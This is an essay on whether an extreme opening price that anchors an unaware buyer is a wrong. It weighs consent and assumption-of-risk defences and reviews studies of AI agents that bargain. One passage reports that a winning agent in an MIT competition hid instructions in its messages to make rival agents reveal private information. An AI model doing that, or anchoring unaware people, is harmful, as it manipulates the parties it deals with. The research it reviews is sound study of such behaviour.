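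Arguing that something outweighs the wrong does little to defend hard bargaining. The seller's main benefit is the $700 that the buyer loses. He might be desperate for rent money while she is rich, but that would excuse one poor seller, not the general practice of anchoring. Even then, he would have a reason to try the service history before anchoring, and perhaps to apologise afterwards. People who say that case B is just haggling don't think he owes anyone an apology, so they must mean that bargaining cancels the wrong.

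Parmer thinks that competitive conventions may serve some common good, and that people give up their claim against manipulation while they take part in them. Gibert objects that negotiators don't give others permission to make their reasoning worse, because if they did, any way of doing it would be acceptable. She thinks a negotiator may play on a man's vanity but may not bring up his secrets to shame him into negotiating badly.

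Parmer replies that people often give up some claims and keep others. Someone who invites a guest into her house can't accuse him of trespassing, but she can object if he smashes the furniture. Likewise, the man whose secrets come out can complain about his loss of privacy even if he has given up any complaint about manipulation. This seems a good reply, but it shows only that bargaining could cancel the wrong of manipulation and leave other wrongs in place, not that it does so when one side has never heard of the tactic.

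Cohen rejects the presumption against manipulation. He counts many small kindnesses as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurity to make a conversation easier, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. If Cohen is right, the seller has no presumption to overcome, but a critic can still object to particular things the seller does, such as making the buyer's judgment worse for his own profit.

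Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. This explains why the same $12,000 would be much worse coming from a friend the buyer had asked for a valuation. It also means that any cancellation depends on what she and the seller accepted when they started to haggle. If she gave up only her complaint about manipulation, she may still object that $8,900 is unfair.

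## The defence from the accepted practice of bargaining

Someone who calls case B ordinary haggling thinks the buyer has no complaint, because she accepted moves like this when she started to discuss the price. Written out in full, the defence looks like this:

1. Price bargaining is a known practice with its own usual moves.
2. People who freely enter a known practice accept its usual moves.
3. An extreme opening offer is a usual move in price bargaining.
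4. A move that someone has accepted does not wrong her.
5. Therefore, an extreme opening offer wrongs nobody who has freely entered a price negotiation.

This argument does not depend on why the seller chose his number, so if it succeeds, it clears the sellers in cases A and B equally, even if only the seller in B is a manipulator. Its success depends largely on what it means to "accept" a move, and on whether the move is just the high number or also its use to distort the buyer's estimate.

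### Poker and bluffing

Albert Carr gave the defence its best-known form in 1968, when he compared business to poker. According to Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie*, Carr thought business had a special code of ethics and that managers were morally bound only to obey the law. A poker player who loses to a bluff may be annoyed, but nobody has cheated him, and Carr thought much the same of people bluffed in business. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, quote White, who attributed success in negotiation to a "capacity both to mislead and not to be misled".

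Korobkin, Moffitt and Welsh write in *The Law of Bargaining* that bargaining resembles poker in two ways. In both, participants see chances to gain by deceiving or exploiting each other, and they have to follow rules that limit how they do it. The second similarity helps the critic of case B. Poker players may bluff but may not mark the cards, so the seller has to show that using an anchor on an unaware buyer is more like bluffing than like marking cards.

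In 1993, Thomas Carson gave a more precise explanation of why bluffing is acceptable. People normally guarantee that their statements are true, but he argued that negotiators agree to give up this guarantee when they talk about their own positions. On this view, if the car seller says "I can't go below $9,000" when he would take $7,000, he hasn't broken a guarantee to the buyer.

Fritz Allhoff argued in 2003 that bluffing is permissible because all rational negotiators should endorse it. Carson (2005), in *The Morality of Bluffing*, objected that not everyone in a business negotiation does endorse it. Sherwood recounts Carson's example of a naive adolescent who is buying a used car and hasn't agreed to bluffing. Allhoff could answer that his claim is about what rational negotiators should endorse, whatever actual buyers think.

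Whether rational negotiators should endorse anchoring depends on whom they expect to face. Suppose the car would sell for $8,200 if neither side anchored. If only the seller anchors, he gains $700, and if only the buyer does, he loses $700. If both anchor, the effects cancel out, but the longer talks cost each of them $100. The seller is therefore better off anchoring whether or not the buyer does, since he gains $700 instead of nothing if she refrains, and loses $100 instead of $700 if she anchors. The same is true for her. Yet each would be $100 better off if both refrained.

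These figures are invented, but if the real costs are similar, people who buy as often as they sell, with equal skill, have no reason to endorse the practice, while a dealer who mostly faces buyers who have never heard of anchoring has a strong reason to endorse it.

Bluffs about reservation prices are easier to endorse because they can protect both sides. Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, points out that negotiators need some idea of each other's limits, but that someone who reveals her limit first may find the other side pushing her toward it. A lie can protect her and still tell the other side something about her limit. In Madrid, a taxi driver told Strudler that he had far too many boxes for the cab. Strudler gave up on him and rented a car, realising too late that the driver had meant the trip would be expensive and had expected him to haggle.

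Sherwood thinks this story counts against Strudler, since the lie kept both men from making a deal. He also imagines a seller who would accept 75% of the list price and a buyer who would pay 90%. If the seller claims he can't give a discount, the buyer claims he can't pay more than 70%, and they believe each other, an overlap of 15 percentage points looks like a gap of 30.

Strudler's reasoning, if it works, also covers much ordinary price inflation. By asking $12,000, the car seller hides his limit and tells the buyer he won't sell cheaply. But the reasoning doesn't cover any amount he added only to anchor the buyer, such as the last $1,000 in case B.

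Not all negotiators think of bargaining as a game. In *Bargaining for Advantage*, Richard Shell describes three schools of bargaining ethics. Members of the Poker School think any legal move is fair, while members of the Idealist School apply the same ethics in a negotiation as elsewhere. Pragmatists are willing to deceive when they have to, but try to avoid it because it damages relationships and reputations. Shell sides with the idealists and advises negotiators never to lie. But it isn't obvious how an idealist would judge case B, since the seller hasn't lied.

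Even if a negotiator may lie about his limit, it doesn't follow that he may name a high price that he would be happy to accept. Lies about limits are tolerable largely because people can guard against them. In Strudler's words, people "expect deception about reservation prices and know how to deal with it". A buyer can ignore "I can't go below $9,000" altogether. An asking price of $12,000 can be harder to resist, though it involves no lie, because the experiments with warnings suggest that it will influence her even if she tries to discount it.

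### What negotiators regard as acceptable

Some survey evidence supports the third premise, that an extreme opening offer is a usual move. In *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining*, Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue (2000) asked MBA students on a semester-long negotiation course to rate thirty deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale from appropriate to inappropriate. A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike, produced five groups. Lewicki and Robinson (1998), in *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics*, had already found five groups that were very similar across two samples.

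*How SINS ful Are You?*, an introduction to the resulting SINS scale by the mediator Pollack, lists the groups as traditional competitive bargaining, attacking an opponent's network, false promises, misrepresentation and inappropriate information gathering. Inflated opening demands belong to the first group, the only one that researchers generally describe as ethical. Schweitzer (2005) cites the 1998 study as evidence that negotiators broadly agree about which tactics are acceptable, but calls it an open question whether people can keep the ethical competitive tactics separate from the unethical ones in practice.

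The grouping by itself shows only that students who tolerated one tactic in a group tended to tolerate the others, not that they approved of high opening demands. The students were also learning to negotiate, so their answers are better evidence of what trained bargainers accept than of what someone buying a car accepts. Acceptance of the five kinds of tactic also varies between countries, so a seller can't assume that a buyer from elsewhere accepts the same tactics.

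There is also some evidence about ordinary consumers, though it concerns lying. Sherwood describes a British study by Mitchell and Chan, based on 22 interviews and 240 questionnaires, that compared fifty kinds of questionable behaviour, six of which involved lying. People thought lying about their finances while negotiating the price of a new car was less wrong than any of the other lies except lying about their age to get a pint of beer. They judged it more leniently than falsely telling a waiter that the soup was cold.

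But people may do something often without thinking it acceptable. Sherwood also cites a study by Triandis and colleagues of 1,583 students in eight countries, who felt bad about lying wherever they were from. In a simulated negotiation, at least 80% in each country lied about how much their company's plant could produce. If we counted whatever most negotiators do as accepted, we would have to count lies that they themselves feel bad about.

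What the survey describes also matters. A student who rates an inflated opening demand as appropriate may be picturing a seller who leaves himself room to come down. To learn what people think of case B, a researcher would have to tell them that the seller chose the number to distort the buyer's estimate and that the buyer had never heard of anchoring. Comparing their ratings with those for case A would show whether they accept the tactic or only the high price.

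### Consent and assumption of risk

If accepting a move means consenting to it, the second premise is probably false. In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum distinguishes between expecting a lie and agreeing to it. Sherwood illustrates the distinction with Gil Hersch's example of someone who has to live in a high-crime neighbourhood because of her commute. She may expect muggers, but she doesn't consent to a mugging. In a similar example from Strudler, a passenger accepts a lift from Marcello, knowing that he sometimes drives drunk and hoping that he is sober. If he is drunk and crashes, she can still complain, although she agreed to the ride.

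The buyer's agreement to the final price doesn't by itself prove that she consented to the anchor either, because she agreed to pay $8,900 after the anchor had raised her estimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many medical ethicists think manipulation undermines the validity of consent.

Sherwood also argues that universal consent to lying would defeat itself. If a car seller and a buyer had agreed that the seller could say anything about the air conditioning, they would have no reason to discuss it. Strudler replies with a parlour game called Liar, Liar, in which players score points by deceiving each other about their lives. They consent to the deception by playing, and the game still works because nobody knows which statements are false.

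Anchoring avoids this problem because an offer keeps its meaning even if both sides know about the tactic. The seller in case E explains what he is doing, and the buyer can still have the car for $12,000. The anchor would probably keep some of its effect too. People could therefore openly consent to anchoring without making it pointless. This makes the silence in case B harder to excuse, since the seller could have told the buyer about the tactic and lost only some of its effect.

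Strudler agrees that people don't generally consent to lies in negotiation. He instead defends lies about reservation prices by appealing to what he calls assumption of risk. A person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. His example is Puritanical Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. Paolo hasn't consented to bluffing, but he knows the others will bluff, and it would be unfair to expect them to change their game for him. He therefore has no complaint when they bluff.

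Fairness is a separate condition because knowingly taking a risk isn't always enough. Strudler imagines a factory worker, Ida, who disables a safety device and injures herself. If the device was too easy to disable, he thinks it unfair to make her bear the loss, and courts have reached similar conclusions. But she did assume the risk if she needed great cunning and persistence to disable it.

Strudler thinks that someone who knowingly and voluntarily negotiates with a car salesperson presumptively assumes the risk of lies about reservation prices, even if he dislikes them. The defender of case B can adapt this argument. A footballer assumes the risk of being tackled without knowing how ligaments tear. Likewise, the buyer knows that she may pay too much, and perhaps she can assume that risk without knowing how it could happen.

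But knowing about a risk matters partly because it lets a person take precautions, and the precautions against an inflated price differ from those against an anchor. A buyer who worries that the price is inflated can make a low counteroffer and wait. To protect herself from an anchor, she can write down her own estimate before she hears the price, or list reasons why the price is too high. A buyer who knows only that the price may be inflated may make a low counteroffer, but base it on an estimate that the anchor has already raised. So the buyer in case B plausibly assumes the risk of a high price, but not the risk that the anchor will influence her judgment.

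### Licence for the offer and licence for the pull

Even if opening high is a usual move in bargaining, using the number to distort someone's estimate may not be. Practices differ in how much the aim behind a permitted move matters. A boxer may punch his opponent in order to hurt him. A footballer may tackle hard to win the ball, but he does wrong if he tackles hoping to break an opponent's leg, even if the tackle looks fair. The seller in case B therefore needs to show that bargaining permits both the high offer and using it to distort the buyer's estimate.

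He might reply that a practice can only have rules about what its participants can see. The buyer can't tell case B from case A, so a rule against choosing a number to anchor the buyer would be useless. This is a good reason not to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the buyer has accepted the tactic. Buyers haven't agreed to perfectly hidden repairs, for example, even though nobody can detect them.

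Feints in sport are a better comparison for the seller. An attacker in football drops one shoulder, the defender shifts his weight, and the attacker goes past him on the other side. The feint exploits an automatic reaction, and it can work even on people who know all about feints. If it were always unfair to exploit a reaction that someone can't fully control, feints would be unfair.

However, defenders know that attackers feint, train against it, and use feints themselves when they have the ball. A defender who falls for one finds out almost immediately and can learn from it. The buyer in case B doesn't know there is anything to train against, and she may go home pleased with her price without ever learning that her estimate moved.

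Two lawyers who have read the negotiation manuals are much more like footballers. Each has learned that opening numbers distort judgments, and each expects the other to know it. Between them, anchoring may well be an accepted move, because they are advised to use it in their professional training. The third premise could then hold for both the offer and its intended effect when lawyers negotiate a settlement, but only for the offer in a private car sale.

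In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, Dees and Cramton (1995) suggest a way to tell what people have really accepted. They have seen students react with outrage after agreeing to prices far above the other side's limit. They also ask why negotiators would keep their limits secret after the deal if deception about them were harmless.

The test would wrongly condemn bluffing in poker if it were applied to individual bluffs, since players often don't want to show a successful one. But they are happy for everyone to know that poker players bluff. The seller in case B has a reason to keep buyers ignorant of the practice itself, because buyers who knew about anchoring might write down their estimates before seeing the car. That suggests he is relying on something they haven't accepted.

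### Newcomers, and buyers who need the car

The first premise assumes that both people know they are bargaining. A buyer who has only shopped in supermarkets might take $12,000 as a fixed price. If her limit were $10,000, she would leave, and they would lose a sale worth $3,000 to them jointly. If her limit were $13,000, she might pay the asking price. She didn't think she was negotiating, so the defence doesn't cover her. This is also true in case A. The hopeful seller can still say that he wasn't trying to influence her estimate, but he can't say that she accepted the conventions of haggling.

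Strudler makes an exception for naive negotiators. They don't understand the risks and aren't to blame for that, so he thinks it may be unfair to treat them as having assumed those risks. He adds that a sophisticated negotiator should avoid the risk of wronging a naive one, which makes a salesperson's job morally treacherous.

This exception is a problem for advocates of anchoring. Orr and Guthrie expected extreme openings to work best against inexperienced counterparts who know little about the item's value. The tactic is therefore most profitable against the people the defence is least likely to cover. The problem remains for a seller who can't tell how experienced a buyer is and doesn't ask.

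Whether the buyer is free to refuse also matters. Sherwood admits that tourists who haggle in a bazaar may consent to the usual lies, some of them grudgingly, but only because they don't need what they are buying. He denies that this is true of people buying essentials such as housing and basic transport, or of managers who have to negotiate as part of their jobs. The buyer in case B needs a car this week, so by his standard she has consented to little.

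This standard seems too strict if it applies to every hard tactic. A seller would have to avoid even a sincere high asking price whenever the buyer needed a car. A more reasonable test is whether the buyer could get a car without haggling. Dees and Cramton mention car dealers with no-haggle prices, and firms that tell buyers what a dealer paid for a car. If a no-haggle dealer is nearby, she is fairly free to avoid haggling, even though she needs a car. If every seller she can reach haggles, her decision to bargain with one of them shows much less about what she accepts.

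### Answering one anchor with another

A negotiator might also defend a hard tactic by saying that the other side would use it on him. Carson's principle of self-defence allows him to deceive the other side about his negotiating position only if they are doing the same to him and are likely to harm him by it. Sherwood objects that these two conditions are almost never met at once, because a lie is unlikely to harm someone who has seen through it.

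That objection is weaker for anchoring. A car seller who recognises a buyer's $4,000 opening offer as an anchor may still drift toward it, so he can know about the tactic and still be harmed by it. A high counteroffer wouldn't correct his judgment, but it might pull the buyer's the other way and limit his loss. In case B, however, the seller makes the first offer and the buyer doesn't know the tactic, so the seller isn't defending himself against anything.

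Under Dees and Cramton's revised Mutual Trust Principle, the duty to avoid a regrettable kind of conduct weakens when people in that setting have no good grounds for trusting each other to avoid it and someone who avoided it anyway would face significant extra burdens or risks. They distinguish such burdens from merely missing out on a benefit. The principle doesn't require proof that the other side is misbehaving.

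In the car sale, a seller who didn't inflate his price at all would lose out by being candid, so this principle excuses the usual inflation to $11,000. It doesn't excuse the extra $1,000, because by asking $11,000 instead of $12,000 he would mainly give up what he could gain from the buyer's mistake, which Dees and Cramton would probably not count as a cost.

Even where the principle excuses a negotiator, Dees and Cramton think the practice may be regrettable, meaning the world would be better with less of it. People can be blameless for joining a practice that leaves everyone worse off, as in the example where each side lost $100 because both anchored. Dees and Cramton want to change such practices by building trust, and they accuse Strudler of giving negotiators a reason not to try.

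### Roles and relationships

A sales manager might say that he is opening a negotiation, as his employer pays him to do, and not distorting anyone's judgment. Applbaum criticises this kind of appeal to professional roles. Any duties a lawyer or an executive has to a client or a company don't remove the wrong to the person on the other side. He compares a contract liar to a contract killer, since in both cases "a promise to wrong another has no moral force".

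Applbaum's point doesn't apply if the tactic doesn't wrong the buyer. Someone who has promised his employer to bargain hard hasn't promised to wrong anyone, so long as hard bargaining is fair to the people he faces. But the manager then has to show that it is fair, and his job title doesn't help him do that.

He could appeal to the benefits of the whole system. Buyers and sellers who look after themselves help to set prices, and perhaps society gains from letting them compete without much restraint. Applbaum thinks people who defend adversarial institutions this way seldom demonstrate the benefits. Sherwood adds that even if bargaining over prices is useful, it doesn't follow that lying is necessary. It also doesn't follow that anchoring is necessary, since a seller and a buyer can agree on a price between $7,000 and $10,000 without either of them misjudging the car.

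A negotiation can also affect people who take no part in it. Sherwood points out that poker players mostly risk their own money, while higher prices in a business deal can fall on customers and taxpayers who never agreed to take part. In the car sale, the buyer's family may have $700 less to live on. This weakens the comparison with poker but can't be decisive, because the family would lose just as much if the buyer were simply a poor negotiator.

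Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship. On this view, people's roles matter less than what they can expect of each other. A buyer and a private seller meet as strangers, each looking for a good price, so neither owes the other advice.

But the two may understand the terms differently. The seller in case B may think that anything short of lying is allowed, while the buyer expects nothing more devious than a high price. If his understanding decides what is allowed, he can permit himself whatever he likes. If hers does, ordinary haggling could become a wrong just because a buyer is unusually trusting. It seems better to ask what both could reasonably be expected to know, which is close to Strudler's test for assuming a risk.

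The terms of a relationship can also be unfair. If everyone knows that a town's only car dealer bullies his customers, bullying may be part of the terms on which people deal with him, but they still have grounds to complain. So Greenspan's suggestion can support the defence only if it is combined with something like Strudler's fairness condition.

### When the defence holds

These objections leave a narrower defence that is still worth having. It applies when four conditions are met:

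- Both sides know the practice, including the tactic's effect on judgment. They don't need to know the psychology, but they need to know enough to take the right precautions.
- Each side can leave at a bearable cost, or deal with someone who doesn't haggle.
- Each side has comparable means of using the tactic and of resisting it.
- Neither side makes false statements of fact to strengthen the effect.

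The third condition comes from Strudler's claim that a bluffing seller protects herself in a way that is "equally and fairly open to you". The condition doesn't require equal talent, so a weak poker player has no complaint against a strong one if both know the game and neither has marked the cards. But a buyer who has never heard of anchoring can't use it deliberately and doesn't know how to resist it, so her position is worse than the weak player's.

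Strudler would probably relax the fourth condition, since he permits some lies about reservation prices. But he thinks lies about material aspects of a deal can be unfair, because the buyer may not get what she thinks she is paying for. The invented rival bid in case D falls somewhere between these two kinds of lie. It concerns the seller's alternatives, not the condition of the car, but the seller presents it as a fact about what someone else will pay. A defence based on open, familiar moves shouldn't cover it.

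Two experienced lawyers who open high against each other can meet all four conditions. Case B meets the fourth, and the second if the buyer can go elsewhere, but it fails the first and third. The accepted practice of bargaining therefore justifies asking a high price, but not exploiting the buyer's ignorance of how the number affects her judgment. The seller may still have done only a minor wrong, or none if Gibert is right that making someone's reasoning worse does not by itself infringe a right.

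The seller in case E comes closer to meeting the conditions. He announces the tactic, which gives the buyer the knowledge she lacked and lets her open at $4,000 in reply. If she is a beginner and he sells cars every week, her means still aren't comparable to his, and two minutes' warning may do little to change that. He could help her more by suggesting that she look up some prices before he names his own.

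## What is known about AI bargainers and opening offers

In case F, an AI agent picks the $12,000. Liang and Xu (2026) mention in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart already uses agents from a firm called Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that a program called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. But researchers have mostly studied agents bargaining with other agents, which gives only indirect evidence about how far an agent's $12,000 would move a human buyer.

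### A seller with instructions to anchor

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* tests the tactic most directly, using simulations. The researchers took 161 items from a collection of online haggling dialogues, each with a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer. Two copies of the same language model haggled over each item twice, with different random personalities, for a total of 322 negotiations per condition.

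In the baseline condition, neither side received advice about anchoring. In another, the seller's instructions explained the anchoring effect and told it to open above its target price, but did not specify a figure. In the last, the buyer's instructions also explained what the seller was doing and suggested countering by keeping its own target in mind, answering with a low figure, and asking what justified the price.

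This table converts the researchers' utility scores back into prices, which are easier to read. A value of 0% means the average final price was at the buyer's target, and 100% means it was at the seller's.

| Model playing both sides | No advice | Seller anchors | Seller anchors, buyer has a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
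| Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |

Suppose the car seller hopes for $9,500 and the buyer hopes to pay $7,500. At GPT-4's rates, they would settle at about $8,620 without the instruction and $9,380 with it. Adding the warning would bring the price down to about $9,200. Depending on the model, the warning undid between a sixth and a half of the increase. All the differences between conditions were statistically significant, although results varied widely from item to item. The warning came with a list of countermeasures, so we can't tell from the experiment which part helped.

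The higher prices don't prove that the opening offer distorted the buyer model's judgment, because nobody asked it to estimate the item's value. In addition, the instruction to use anchoring "to gain an advantage" may have made the seller concede less as well as open higher.

In one pair of transcripts about renting an apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 without the instruction, and the buyer agreed to $2,150. With the instruction, the seller opened at $2,750 and the buyer agreed to $2,450. The higher opening didn't change the buyer's counteroffers, which were $1,530 and then about $1,900 both times. In each negotiation, the buyer then accepted the seller's third price. The buyer paid more in the second because that price was higher, and the seller also hinted that it might include some utilities.

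A buyer that accepts the third price it hears will pay more whenever the seller starts higher and comes down at the same rate, even if the buyer has no opinion of the apartment's value for the opening offer to distort. The buyer's instructions may have encouraged this, since they allowed it to pay more for a really good item or for extra perks. The researchers allowed this to keep too many negotiations from collapsing. Other negotiations may have gone differently, but it's impossible to tell from average prices alone whether buyers paid more because the opening offer distorted their estimates or because they tended to give in.

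The researchers also tested reasoning models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They kept the seller model fixed and changed the buyer. The seller's anchoring raised the price by 29 percentage points on the table's scale when the buyer was Qwen2.5, and by 18 points when the buyer was QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5. With the warning, the increases were 14 points for Qwen2.5 and zero for QwQ.

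OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o only after a warning, when its price rose by 14 points and GPT-4o's by 22. Without a warning, the increases were 28 and 27 points respectively. Long reasoning isn't a dependable defence by itself, but it seems to help more when the model has been warned.

After each negotiation, both models filled in a satisfaction survey designed for human negotiators. The researchers read 50 of the negotiations between copies of GPT-4o, and in 32 of them the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller anchored, even though prices were higher. They suggest that the buyer treated the seller's reduction of a high price as a success. A model's answers may only imitate what people write after getting a discount, so they are weak evidence about how a human buyer would feel. If people react this way, however, a buyer pleased with her discount has little reason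 to question the opening price.

### Opening prices and final prices

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, report that anchoring persists in newer models. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 bargaining games against a copy of itself. The seller's cost varied between 20 and 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. They expressed each game's opening and final prices as fractions of the distance from the seller's cost to the buyer's limit.

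The rank correlation between the two fractions was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. A correlation of 1 would mean that the games ranked in the same order by opening price and by final price. The correlation stayed high when the researchers varied the randomness of the models' answers, though Claude's ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks. The models chose their own openings, so whatever made a seller open high may also have made it hold out for more. The price scaling can also produce a correlation by itself. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45. With a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, those prices scale to 0.75 and 0.63. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they scale to 0.25 and 0.13. High openings would then seem to lead to high final prices, even though only the costs and limits differed.

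Ríos and colleagues found that many of the sellers' opening offers clustered at 50 and other round numbers, whatever the seller's cost. They call this "semantic anchoring". It may make a seller predictable, but it describes how the seller picks a number, not how the number influences the buyer.

Liang and Xu found a similarly high correlation in a supply-chain game, and there too it can arise without bias. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on how many units to order and what the buyer would pay. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 or 40 units.

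When buyers opened, the correlation between opening offers and final terms was 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment. But buyers with high demand opened at 77.8 units on average, and those with low demand at 41.6. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60 in the shops, and at those prices the order that maximises the two sides' joint profit equals average demand. The buyers therefore opened close to the most profitable quantities, and two unbiased bargainers would have finished close to them too. Sellers, who didn't know the demand, opened at about 60 units on average. Their openings couldn't reflect whether the best order was 80 or 40, so we should expect a much weaker correlation when they opened, with or without anchoring.

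Buyers in this game got 54.1% of the joint profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, which suggests that opening offers did not have a strong effect. However, the agents knew the costs and the retail price, so they could work out their own expected profit from any offer. An anchor therefore had less room to influence them than it would in a used-car sale, which fits Orr and Guthrie's finding that anchors affect better-informed negotiators less.

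An average over all openings could also hide the effect of unusually aggressive ones. Gemini-3-Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the joint profit in its first offers. Against the leading models from OpenAI and Alibaba, it got 66.7% as the buyer and 47.9% as the seller, the best result in each role. Liang and Xu link this success partly to its openings. But the models also differed in how they made concessions, and nobody tested whether Gemini would do worse with modest openings.

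*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a simulated camera sale with more direct changes to the opening offer. The seller opened at either $550 or $520 in some versions, and the buyer opened in another. The average price was lower when the buyer opened. This fits anchoring, but a seller who hears a low offer may also conclude that the buyer won't pay much.

Some of the smaller models in these simulations bargained erratically. A buyer running on GPT-4o-mini, for example, named a price and then made lower offers. A person who did that would probably annoy the seller, so an agent's response to an opening offer may not be a good guide to how a person would respond.

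### Agents that trade for people

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what style. The agents then bargained with each other without consulting the employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

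Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods based on only one run. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, or Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable at the time. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which are sizeable differences given the median price of $12.

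People didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where the two ends meant that one side or the other had been treated unfairly. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed runs and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance.

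Anthropic didn't test how much of Opus's advantage came from its opening prices. In one example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed for it. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Since buyers bid above Opus's asking price, $60 wasn't an extreme anchor, and Haiku may have asked too little. A model that judges value better could do well in this market without exploiting anyone's bias.

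Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for the items they sold than other sellers did, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for these higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

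People ask more for better things, so the data can't establish that a high asking price brings in more money and a tough manner adds nothing. A skateboard with a $60 asking price may sell for more than one at $30 only because it is better. To measure the effect of the asking price itself, Anthropic would have had to randomly assign agents different asking prices for the same item.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, a book exchange across six of the company's offices. Each participant brought a book to give away, talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and sent an agent to trade for them. Participants also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to how little the agents knew about participants' preferences.

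According to the French technology site Clubic, 201 employees took part in the book exchange. Half of the agents had instructions to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to try to ensure that everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents were twice as likely to accept a lower-ranked book. Even so, ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher on a measure based on Claude's ranking of the books, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running on Haiku. Anthropic reran the exchange dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

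The agents in this experiment traded books, so there was no opening price to anchor anyone. A ruthless agent could refuse a bad swap without distorting anyone's judgment. The small effect of ruthlessness is therefore weak evidence about case F, where the agent names a number to change what the buyer thinks the car is worth.

Instructions mattered much more in the simulations where the seller had to open above its target. This may be partly because those instructions specified exactly what the model should do with its price, whereas "ruthless" leaves the method open. But at least one buyer in Project Deal asked his agent to "lowball at first", and aggressive buyers as a group still didn't pay less. Sellers in that market could wait for a better offer from someone else, while the simulated buyers and sellers had only each other.

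A competition at MIT provides far more negotiations. Liang and Xu report 182,812, on subjects including job contracts and leases, between agents whose instructions came from 286 people. According to Clubic, one of the most successful agents hid instructions in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal private information. This exploits a weakness in how language models handle text, which a human buyer doesn't share. Michelle Vaccaro, who analysed the competition, warns that what works against an AI agent is not the same as what works against a person. An agent that wins against other agents may therefore have learned nothing useful about people.

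### Agents that bargain with people

Personal AI agents in the United States already negotiate their users' bills with customer service departments, according to Clubic. There is little research on agents bargaining with people. We can't infer the effect of the opening offers from the deal rate in the car-price experiment mentioned earlier.

Liang and Xu also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained with suppliers run by language models. The suppliers reproduced many patterns found when people bargain with each other, but they needed guidance about their minimum acceptable profit to behave stably. These similarities make it more plausible that an agent's high opening offer would influence a person as another person's would, but they aren't direct evidence of that influence.

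People and models may also open differently. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares them in a negotiation with a bargaining zone from $225,000 to $235,000. When the parties could exchange only numbers, human buyers opened near the middle of the zone, with a median of $229,800, and people reliably settled at around $230,000. Model buyers all opened at $225,000, the bottom of the zone. Someone used to human openings might mistake an agent's $225,000 offer for determination, when the agent would have made the same offer to anyone.

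None of these experiments isolates the anchoring effect of an AI agent's opening offer on a person. To do that in case F, researchers could have the same agent open at $9,000 with some buyers and $12,000 with others, chosen at random, and then follow the same rule for concessions. They would also need to ask each buyer privately, before and after the opening offer, what she thinks the car is worth and the most she would pay. If buyers paid more after the $12,000 offer but their answers hadn't changed, the agent would have gained by some means other than anchoring, perhaps by leaving itself more room to come down.

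*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for negotiating agents, already has part of this design. It randomises how harsh a simulated counterpart's first offer is and hides the setting from the agent, so the agent can't work out the counterpart's limit from that offer. The offer still carries some information, because the software calculates it from the limit. With human buyers, researchers could remove that information as de Haan and Linde did, by telling one group that a computer had drawn the opening number at random.

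The *EvoEmo* simulations can't show whether an agent gains from studying the person it faces, because the buyers were simulated too. In another comparison, researchers could have one agent use the same high opening with every buyer and another choose its opening after reading the buyer's messages for signs of inexperience. If both agents got the same prices, reading the messages would have given the second agent no advantage over what a seller can already learn from a negotiation manual.

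## Whether an AI agent's superior knowledge changes the answer

In case F, an AI agent acting for the seller opens at $12,000, and the buyer's estimate and the final price rise exactly as they do in case B. According to the parity argument, the two cases therefore deserve the same verdict, whether that verdict is that opening high to shift an unaware buyer's estimate is permissible or that it is a minor wrong.

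The parity argument is only that the tactic is no worse when a machine uses it, so it doesn't excuse the agent. The bargaining defence fails in case B because the buyer doesn't know the tactic and can't answer it in kind, and the same is true in case F.

The argument for parity still needs the premise that nothing else about case F matters, including what the agent knows, how many people it bargains with and whether it intends anything. The same words and the same effect aren't enough to establish parity, because the sellers in cases A and B share both, yet most accounts of manipulation treat them differently.

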